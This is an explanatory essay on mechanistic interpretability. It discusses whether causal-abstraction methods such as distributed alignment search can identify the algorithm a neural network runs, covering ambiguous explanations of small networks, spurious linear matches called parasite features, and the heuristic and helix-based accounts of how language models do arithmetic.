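The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a search will find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with a small reversible neural network in place of the rotation. For the network trained on the pairs puzzle, two of the three algorithms that Geiger and colleagues had tested now scored almost perfectly in every layer. The third, which passes on the identity of the first object, stayed near 50%, as it had with a rotation.

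Although we have other reasons to doubt this algorithm, further tests suggest that the method rejected it because the map was probably too small to store such a complicated correspondence. The network gave different activations to all 1.28 million inputs that the researchers sampled, so the first object's identity was apparently still there. When they trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those swaps, but on the full set of 1.28 million it never got above 55%. In the first layer, the closest inputs with the same two equalities were about 20 times closer together than the closest inputs with different ones, which would make inputs with the same equalities hard to separate.

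One experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. It answers B in the first case and A in the second. Of the sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But with a flexible map, the algorithm scored 100% in models of every size when their weights were still random.

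A model that can't do the task can still match an algorithm that can, because the score is based on swaps. A swap between two different sentences creates a combination that the map can send to any activations, so an untrained model only needs some activations that lead to each name. A run without a swap would immediately expose the mismatch.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, yet the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. A linear map scored that well only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. The researchers say they can't formally justify concluding that the model represents the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned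 part of the task.

The flexible maps failed one test, scoring low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. They had generalized to new sentences with familiar names, which was enough to pass the usual check on held-out swaps, but they hadn't captured a relation that holds for names in general.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Stricter maps may not solve the problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found many explanations of the same network without using rotations or anything more flexible. Its networks were small enough for the researchers to search through the possibilities instead of relying on gradient descent.

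The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. In a separate search, they proposed two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms had mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

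The total of 45,702 explanations combines different kinds of ambiguity. If one algorithm fits several circuits, we don't know where the network runs it, or the network may contain more than one working copy. This ambiguity is at Marr's implementational level. If several algorithms fit one circuit, we don't know which algorithm the circuit runs, so the ambiguity is at the algorithmic level. The paper counts both kinds as incompatible explanations.

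The tests also differ in strength. The interpretations of circuits only had to fit together from one layer to the next, and labels can do that in ordinary runs without surviving a swap. Suppose an XOR network has two hidden units:

M₁ = x₁ + x₂

M₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

Y = 3M₁ − 4M₂.

| Inputs equal to 1 | M₁ | M₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

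We could read M₁ as "or", by counting 1 and 2 as true, and M₂ as "and", by counting only 1.5 as true. We could also read M₁ as "and" and M₂ as "or". Under both readings, the network computes "or, but not and", and the labels are right for every input. If we take the base (0, 1) and give M₁ its value from (0, 0), which is 0, the output becomes −2, which we can count as 0. The first reading predicts this, because "or" is now false. The second predicts 1, because "and" was already false and "or" is still true. The first reading predicts the correct output for every swap of this kind, so interchange interventions can distinguish the two readings even though the activations alone cannot.

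The 159 mappings did pass such tests, so they are better evidence than the 45,543 interpretations. But apart from a little added noise, XOR has only four inputs, and so only 16 combinations of base and source. With so few possible experiments, it isn't surprising that more than one algorithm is consistent with all of them.

Slightly larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These networks had far more capacity than a single logic gate requires. Training networks to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that a network with less spare capacity may be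 less ambiguous, though it would still have more than one explanation.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behavior. If the earlier layers contain at least one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that ambiguity about location can occur outside toy logic problems. The researchers did not interpret those circuits, so the result doesn't show that several algorithms fit the larger network.

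### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If a network has no single correct interpretation, it may still be possible to find out whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The test behind their scores for sorting and counting procedures does not require anyone to say what either network's procedure is:

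1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can convert one into the other.
3. Repeat this n times for each network, and count how often the network's own variant was closer. Call the count s.

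The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks work in the same way, the variant should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If they work differently, the variant should always be closer, so s is 2n and the score is 0. For example, ten rounds give 20 comparisons, and an s of 15 gives a score of 0.5.

Sun and Toneva applied the test to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same circuit for this task, but that the two families use different ones. The scores mostly matched those findings, averaging 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other and 0.13 between families, although two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high. If the test is reliable, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply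 the interpretation to one more than ten times its size.

The method still requires choosing a kind of map, because it measures similarity by linear maps. It also depends on knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, and in these experiments Sun and Toneva took that information from the earlier circuit studies. If 85 different circuits can each perform the task, it isn't obvious which components to treat as irrelevant. The test can answer a version of Marr's question about the child and the cash register, because it can show whether two systems share a procedure without identifying that procedure.

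### Underdetermination at the algorithmic level

In Marr's scheme, two machines can compute the same function by different algorithms. When the maps are unrestricted and the theorem's assumptions hold, even complete access to a network's internals doesn't help tell apart the algorithms that fit inside it, because interchange interventions rule out only those that its behavior already ruled out. By contrast, Anderson, whose mimicry argument concerned behavior, thought that direct observation would seem to settle which algorithm a machine uses.

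Restricting the map restores much of the experiments' ability to reject algorithms. If only rotations are allowed, for example, experiments can again reject the selection algorithm. We can therefore say whether a network runs an algorithm only after specifying which maps are allowed. Even then, more than one algorithm may pass, as the XOR networks show, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that linear maps can also produce spurious matches.

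One reply is that none of this matters much, because an explanation should be judged by whether it helps us predict and control a system, and several explanations can do that equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers this view, and Wu and colleagues used a similar argument in 2024 to defend distributed alignment search against the objection that it can work through normally dormant pathways. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

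The reply is convincing when one algorithm has several locations in a network, because an engineer who wants to change the network's answer can use any location that works. The reply also holds when two algorithms each correctly predict the effects of their own interventions, since both descriptions are then true and neither has to be the only one.

But the reply doesn't justify the maps in the theorem. To make the selection algorithm fit, we had to work out its answer to all 600 swaps between different inputs and then choose activations to match, so the map predicted none of those answers. The flexible maps for Pythia had a milder form of this weakness, because they failed on names outside their training data. Someone who cares only about prediction and control therefore has a good reason to reject these maps.

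The comparison with mechanics also goes further than the experiments justify. Physicists can prove that the two formulations of mechanics make all the same predictions, but two algorithms that pass the same 16 swaps may still predict different results when a network receives unfamiliar inputs or loses some of its units. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms predict different results when a network loses some of its circles.

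## Which mappings between network and algorithm should count

The maps in the theorem are easy to reject, because constructing them requires working out every answer first. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a harder case, in which the map fits on one line. In their second circuit for the pairs puzzle, D₂ computes the whole answer from all four inputs and nothing uses D₁. The map is B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = [D₁ = D₂].

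If the first pair matches, D₁ is 1, and D₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. If the first pair differs, D₁ is 0, and D₂ is 0 exactly when the second pair matches. Either way, D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so B₂ = [A₃ = A₄]. The answer, D₂, is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. These are the rules of the circuit with three equality gates.

| First pair | Second pair | D₁, D₂ | B₁, B₂ | Answer |
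|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |
| matches | differs | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| differs | matches | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| differs | differs | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |

Interventions work as well, although some require a new rule for D₂. We can control the new variables separately and in any order, as we can control the gates of the first circuit.

It still seems wrong to say that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm. If B₁ gets stuck at the wrong value in the first circuit, the answer is wrong, but if D₁ gets stuck in the second, the answer doesn't change, because B₁ and B₂ change together, which preserves their equality. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that if someone solved the puzzle in the second way, we might not want to say they had found the same solution. It is hard to find a restriction on maps that excludes this case without also excluding the rotations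 that trained networks need.

### Linear maps

Most researchers who study language models allow only linear maps, and this restriction excludes the second circuit. In a run where the first pair matches, replacing B₁ with its value from a run where the first pair differs should reverse the answer, so D₂ has to fall if it was 1 and rise if it was 0. But the effect of a linear swap depends only on the difference between the source and the base. That difference is the same from (1, 1) to (0, 1) as from (1, 0) to (0, 0), so a linear swap pushes D₂ in the same direction in both cases.

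Another reason to favor linear maps is that later parts of a system can easily use a quantity they can recover by a weighted sum, since a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption when they use linear regression to match brain recordings to a model's features. In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although some linear features need several dimensions.

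In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store them in a nonlinear form, which they called "onion" representations. The direction of a vector identifies the symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the position. In a simplified version, A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the three positions have sizes 100, 10 and 1. The network then stores the sequence A, B, A as 100 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0), or (101, 10). The first number combines the As from every position, so no direction holds the first symbol alone. One can still recover the sequence by reading off the largest part, subtracting it, and repeating with what remains. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for the first symbol.

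A non-linear result can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a model trained on games of Othello represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and others then found a linear representation by asking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black. A disc is black exactly when the answers to "is it the mover's?" and "is black to move?" are the same, so the two descriptions are related as the variables D and B are.

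Researchers therefore need facts about the particular network to justify the linear restriction. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and point out that researchers who search only linear maps can learn little about whether networks encode information linearly, because they have already assumed it. Some neuroscientists find linear maps too permissive, while others find them too strict.

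### Meaning and simplicity

Some philosophers would restrict maps according to what a system's states represent. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". On this view, an intervention counts only if it acts on a state that means something to the system. We would then ask whether anything in the second circuit represents that the second pair matches. The equality of D₁ and D₂ carries this information, but no part of the circuit compares them.

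A representation should be something the system uses, so whether the restriction excludes the second circuit depends on what "use" means. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to count indirect use, in which a complicated operation on the circuit has the effect that a change in the variable should have. Many philosophers explain a state's meaning by its causal role in the system. If we identify that role by finding the algorithm, we can't also use the meaning to decide which algorithm the system runs.

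An independent account of meaning would avoid the circle. For example, a state could be said to represent whatever training shaped it to track. Gradient descent could not have shaped D₁, since changing D₁ never changes the loss. But if an engineer typed the weights of a trained network into a second machine by hand, this account would have the odd consequence that only the first machine's states represent anything, even though both machines would respond identically to every input and intervention.

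Simplicity is another possible standard, but it can apply to the algorithm or to the map. One reason to prefer simple algorithms, according to Geiger, Harding and Icard, is that people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favor compact descriptions. This doesn't help with the second circuit, because the description we want to reject is simpler. The three-gate algorithm needs three equality gates, while the second circuit needs one for D₁ and three for D₂.

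We could also count the complexity of the map. Defining B₂ from D₁ and D₂ takes one more equality gate, which brings the first description to four gates. The second circuit needs no map, so its total is also four. The totals would differ if we treated the four-input function as a single basic gate, but we can't determine from the circuit whether to do that.

Sutter and colleagues compare this problem with an older one about probes. A powerful enough probe can memorize a property even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels, or how long a description of the probe must be. They never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and the same question applies to alignment maps.

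### Predicting new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on generalization. Suppose a child solves the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the three-gate algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to solve a puzzle that pairs shapes with arrows. The child only has to recognize whether the arrows match, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state we called "the second pair matches" applied to faces at most.

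The same standard applies to maps, and the flexible maps for Pythia failed it on unfamiliar names. A map based on how the network itself stores a variable is more likely to work on inputs the researcher never tried.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, turned this idea into a practical test. They wanted to predict whether a language model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt was correct, without knowing the right answer. One of their tasks was the price-range question from the Alpaca experiment, with the dollar sign replaced by the sign for lira. The currency makes no difference to the comparison, but changes like this one lowered the models' accuracy. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a variable that distributed alignment search has already located on ordinary prompts:

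1. Run the model on the new prompt. Record its answer, y, and its activations in the dimensions that hold the variable.
2. Put those activations into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Measure how strongly the model now favors y.

In symbols, the score is

average over ordinary prompts b of P(y | variable from the new prompt, everything else from b).

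For example, suppose the variable records whether a price is within its range, and the model outputs "yes" for a price in lira. If its usual check produced that answer, copying the activations that encode the variable from the lira prompt into a dollar prompt with an out-of-range price should change the dollar answer from "no" to "yes". If the dollar answer stays "no", something other than the usual check produced the lira answer, which is then more likely to be wrong.

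Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognize correct answers from activations chosen without causal analysis. They used five tasks, including factual recall and multiple-choice questions, and measured AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing). On ordinary prompts, the methods based on causal variables did about as well as confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar prompts, they did clearly better, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

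This is good evidence that some linear maps capture structure that matters beyond the inputs used to find them. It doesn't establish that linear maps generalize better than non-linear ones, because the comparison was between causal variables and other features. The method also depends on the possibility that a network uses a different algorithm on some inputs. So if a map stops working on new prompts, the map may have been wrong from the start, or the network may have switched algorithms. If the network still answers the new prompts correctly, we have more reason to think the map was wrong.

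Generalization can't exclude the second circuit while its inputs are limited to 0s and 1s, because there are only 16 possible inputs and the map works for all of them. Generalization matters only when we ask about something further, such as what the circuit would do with new kinds of objects or after more training. The three-gate description makes a prediction about arrows, but we have no reason to trust that prediction for a circuit that computes its answer in one step.

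### Dormant directions

Linear maps can also mislead. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that arises from combining two perpendicular directions: one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and one that doesn't vary between inputs but would change the output if activated.

Suppose the first direction has the value −1 or 1, depending on the input, and the second is always 0. An experimenter takes (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and replaces the base's component along the diagonal, which weights the two directions equally, with the source's. This adds 1 to both values and produces (0, 1). The second value is now nonzero for the first time, so the output changes, and the diagonal appears to hold a variable that the network uses.

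Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a swap isn't wrong merely because part of it falls in a direction that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores a real variable as (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and later layers read only the second number. The first number has no effect, but it is still part of how the network stores the variable, and swapping the whole diagonal is a reasonable way to change the variable. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.

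### Parasite features

The parasite features described earlier combine a direction that detects one thing with a direction that steers another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard Makelov's illusions as a special case. In general, neither direction has to be idle. A language model may use a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are". A parasite feature combines the direction that detects gender with the direction that steers number. Swapping this feature's value may even produce a state that the model often reaches on other inputs, so checking for unnatural activations won't always expose the parasite.

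Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can create such a connection under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two classes, and another must control the output once a state lies far enough along it. The two directions must not be parallel, and the states must satisfy

gap ÷ spread > (reach + threshold) ÷ separation.

The threshold is how far along the steering direction a state must lie to determine the output. The gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and that threshold, and the reach is the largest absolute steering value of any ordinary state. The separation is the distance between the two classes along the detecting direction, and the spread is the largest difference within one class.

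Suppose masculine subjects have detecting values from −2.1 to −1.9 and feminine subjects from 1.9 to 2.1. All the subjects are singular, with steering values from −1.1 to −0.9. The model writes "is" when the steering value is below −0.5 and "are" when it is above 0.5. The left side is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and the right side is (1.1 + 0.5) ÷ 3.8, or about 0.42. When the directions are perpendicular, the map can move a state along the steering direction by any chosen multiple of the difference in detecting values, and here any multiple between 0.42 and 2 works. With a multiple of 1, a feminine source moves a masculine base's steering value from about −1 to about 3, so the model writes "are". Another masculine source moves it by at most 0.2, so the model still writes "is".

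With a rotation, we can't choose the multiple, so the conditions are stricter. Half the separation must exceed the reach plus the threshold, and the spreads along the two directions must add up to less than twice the gap. The numbers in this example also satisfy these conditions.

The theorem also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers in ordinary runs, a condition the paper doesn't list. A competent model breaks the gender rule in those runs, so the rule can't be an exact abstraction of the model. In their experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues required only that a swap between genders change the verb and a swap within one gender leave it unchanged.

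They tested Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights that handles subject-verb number agreement well. The map rotated the activations at the subject's last token, then applied a linear change to just two of the rotated dimensions. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. With this map, the subject's gender strongly controlled the verb's number, while rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. In another model, Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so a plain rotation may be enough to find a parasite feature there.

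To see what the map captured, the researchers moved runs of Pythia-1b to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. Ordinary sentences were separated by gender along one diagonal, in a region where the verb stayed the same. The output changed from singular to plural along the other diagonal. When the researchers repeated the test with actual number agreement, ordinary singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

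Parasite features can also generalize to new words, so a map that works on unfamiliar words may still be spurious. In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used sentences such as "The movie was excellent and superb". They trained a map to make the topic, entertainment or food, control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. The test sentences used none of the nouns or adjectives from training, but swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37. Swaps within a topic also shifted the odds, which complicates the result.

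### The carry in two-digit addition

A carry in addition is a more serious case than gender controlling the number of a verb, which no researcher would propose. A model that adds correctly could well have a variable for the carry. The benchmark *MIB* includes an algorithm that adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a third variable to record whether to carry. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry (1) with the source's (0) should change the answer from 91 to 81.

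Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find its carry variable. The slightly more flexible map of Sutter, Yao and colleagues appeared to find it, most clearly in layer 20. But the plane looked like the one for gender. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, and the answer changed by 10 along the other.

The researchers then removed the two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. If the model depended on these dimensions for the carry, removing them should have lowered accuracy far more, since a model that never carried would get only about 55% of random sums right. The small drop was still larger than the typical variation among the random removals (0.13 percentage points), so the model may make some use of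 the dimensions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues add that language models can compensate for removed parts, so another part of the model might have supplied the carry once these dimensions were gone. They therefore treat the result as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the dimensions for addition.

In their other test, which doesn't depend on removing anything, they trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and every map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. We can write an algorithm to match each of these results. The one for 7 adds the two numbers correctly, then adds 7 if its carry variable is 1 and subtracts 7 if the ones digits of the input need a carry. The last two steps cancel in every ordinary run, so the sum is right. But replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 gives 84 instead of 91. Since the same kind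 of map supports all nine of these contrived algorithms, its success with 10 is weak evidence for the sensible one.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious match doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable. The model may store one non-linearly. Rotations may therefore be too limited to find it, but a slightly more flexible mapping is enough to produce a false match.

### Implementation and explanation

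Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to these problems by separating implementation from explanation. Their definition of implementation mentions a suitable class of translations, but they are inclined to accept any class. On this view, the second circuit implements the three-gate algorithm. That description is true, but it is a poor explanation if we want to know what the circuit would do with new objects or after further training. They still think it is useful to have a notion of implementation that doesn't depend on how a system learns.

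They also argue that the permissive view follows from a common account of causal explanation, on which explaining something means being able to say what would happen if things were different. Even with a strange map, we can answer every such question about the algorithm and change one variable without disturbing the others. Anyone who wants to exclude the map has to appeal to something beyond this kind of control.

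Sutter, Yao and colleagues want a stricter standard, under which a feature must be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reaches its output. A faithful feature must match under swaps, and its two sides must also be causally connected in the model's normal operation. They don't fully define that connection, but they offer two signs that it is missing: the concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect where the other changes the output. Neither sign is necessary, so a parasite feature could show neither of them.

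The disagreement is partly about words, since both groups would refuse to explain a model's verbs by the gender of its subjects. But the choice of definition affects Marr's question about the child and the cash register. If every reversible map counts, a network that memorized a table of sums also adds by carrying, provided it meets the theorem's assumptions. Saying that two systems use the same algorithm would then mean little more than that they give the same answers. This permissive definition is clear, but answering Marr's question under it requires a theory of explanation that Geiger, Harding and Icard only outline. The stricter standard keeps the question meaningful, although nobody has yet turned that standard into a complete test.

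## Whether a collection of heuristics is an algorithm

The clock, the pizza and the circuit of three equality gates can each be written down in a few lines. Researchers who studied arithmetic in ordinary language models found a less tidy heuristic ensemble, in which many narrow rules each apply to some inputs and their combined outputs produce the answer. If a model contains nothing more orderly than this, it is unclear what Marr's algorithmic level would describe.

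### A bag of rules for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models calculate by a general method, as children do when they add in columns, or recall answers from their training data. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt was a single operation, such as "226 − 68 =". For Llama3-8B, all the numbers were between 0 and 1,000, because its tokenizer encodes each of these as one token rather than as separate digits.

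The researchers first swapped activations between prompts, one component at a time, to find the parts that affect the answer. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. For each operator, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough, or about 3,200 in total.

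Many of these neurons respond to recognizable patterns. One fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights favor the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or lies in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such pattern. It counted a match when the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the pattern.

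Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers it favors. For operands a and b and a possible answer c,

score(c) = Σ (activation of neuron j on a and b) × (weight of neuron j for c),

summed over the neurons, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose that four rules apply to 226 − 68 and each gives one vote to every answer that fits it. The rule for 150 to 180 is the one found in Llama3-8B, and the other three are invented for illustration.

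| Answer | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Even | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No single rule picks out 158, but it is the only number that satisfies all four. It would still be the only match without the rule about even numbers, but if the rule about the last digit were removed, the five other even numbers from 150 to 160 would match too.

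Nikankin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they disabled real neurons. When they set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on other prompts. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

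These experiments show that the labels identify neurons that matter for particular sums. The account explains mistakes less well. The researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and found that, on average, more rules applied to the prompts it got wrong. The neurons did give the right answer slightly less support on those prompts, but the average difference is too small to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

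Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B from the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic to the end of training. The final set formed gradually, and disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The heuristics didn't replace an earlier method or give way to a later one, whereas in the networks trained on modular addition, a general procedure replaced the memorized answers.

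### Circles, rough sizes and last digits

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), published a few months later, describes two of the same models very differently. It examines GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that each model represents a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. These quantities place the number on a line and on four circles at once, a shape the paper calls a generalized helix.

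For 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 combines 6 and 9 to give 5, the last digit of the answer. The circle of period 2 gives 1, since the answer is odd. On the circle of period 100, 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. All four circles put 95 and 195 in the same place, so the model needs the line, or something like it, to tell them apart.

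To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activations and 3.09 when they fitted a polynomial instead. They then traced the calculation through the model:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position.
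2. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
3. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, after the procedure for modular addition. But they couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two helices in the second step, where the clock and pizza algorithms differ, so their evidence is stronger for the circular representations than for the clock algorithm. They also acknowledge that the clock might be one method in an ensemble. The helix for a + b had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

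The two studies probably describe many of the same neurons. Both found that a small share of the neurons in the later feed-forward layers does most of the arithmetic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these neurons' inputs are periodic in a, b and a + b, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that follows the period-10 circle for a + b will respond to sums with certain last digits, so it will look like a last-digit rule. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that periodic features are only part of the mechanism, because many other rules contribute, especially across four operators.

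*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. For 36 + 59, one path combines approximate values to get about 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. This method works whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5, and it doesn't require carrying. A model that adds this way would not need the carry variable that researchers have looked for in Llama-3.1-8B.

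All three accounts of addition combine rough size with exact facts about remainders. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem describes small networks similarly, as adding up support from several overlapping sets of answers. Voting by partial rules is therefore compatible with a short general procedure, but it is uncertain how much of the voting such a procedure covers.

Results from other tasks are also mixed. The interpretability company Goodfire describes a model that uses circles to work out a month. To add 8 to 6, the model computes remainders in parallel on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, which together represent 14. Goodfire steered the model along all the circles at once to test whether they affect the answer. If the model uses the same circles for months as for ordinary sums, it has a reusable procedure rather than a set of rules about particular sums.

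Factual questions can also involve intermediate steps. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas by getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They caution that this kind of tracing works only for some prompts. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found many separate heuristics in a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game.

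This evidence favors a mixture of general procedures and narrow rules. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. How a model reads numbers also matters. Some models read each digit as a separate token, so they need further steps to combine the digits and could more easily learn to add in columns.

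### The argument that the algorithmic level is missing

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorization, but something in between. One could go further and argue that these models have no algorithmic level:

1. An algorithm is general and compact. It works for every input of the right kind, and its description is much shorter than a list of the answers.
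2. The mechanism that the researchers found is neither. It fails on some sums, and it consists of thousands of neurons with rules of their own.
3. That mechanism accounts for nearly all of the model's success at arithmetic, so no better algorithm is hidden elsewhere.
4. Therefore nothing lies between the model's input-output function and its weights for the algorithmic level to describe.

Requiring an algorithm to be general is too strict. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets many problems wrong, but follows a procedure that a psychologist can write down. Marr asked for a representation and a procedure that operates on it, and didn't require the procedure to be correct.

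The case for requiring compactness is stronger. Without that requirement, a network that had memorized every sum would count as running an algorithm whose only step is to look up the answer. To support simple algorithms, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the tendency of people and networks to learn compact solutions. That tendency is a reason to try short algorithms first, but it doesn't show that longer ones aren't algorithms. Even ordinary column addition includes a table of 100 single-digit sums.

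Compactness is also a matter of degree. A list of answers for every pair of whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000 would have 501,501 entries. Nikankin and colleagues' account of addition in Llama3-8B involves 3,200 neurons. If a short rule could stand in for each neuron, the account would be much longer than the method taught in school but much shorter than the list.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's results bear on the separate question of whether a short rule can stand in for a neuron. They selected 4,587 neurons in GPT-J and replaced each one's input with a formula containing 27 fitted numbers, in place of 4,096 incoming weights. The formulas gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. But together they contain about 124,000 fitted numbers, while a table of all the sums tested has only 10,000 answers, so even this improved neuron-by-neuron description is longer than the table.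 By contrast, the three steps that move, combine and read the helices can be described in a short paragraph.

The same mechanism can therefore look sprawling or compact, depending on how detailed the description is. This weakens the second premise, because a long list of neurons doesn't rule out a shorter description that researchers haven't found yet. The networks that do modular addition also have many neurons, and they looked disorderly until someone noticed the circles. But the possibility of a better description isn't evidence that one exists, and the formulas lost a quarter of the performance.

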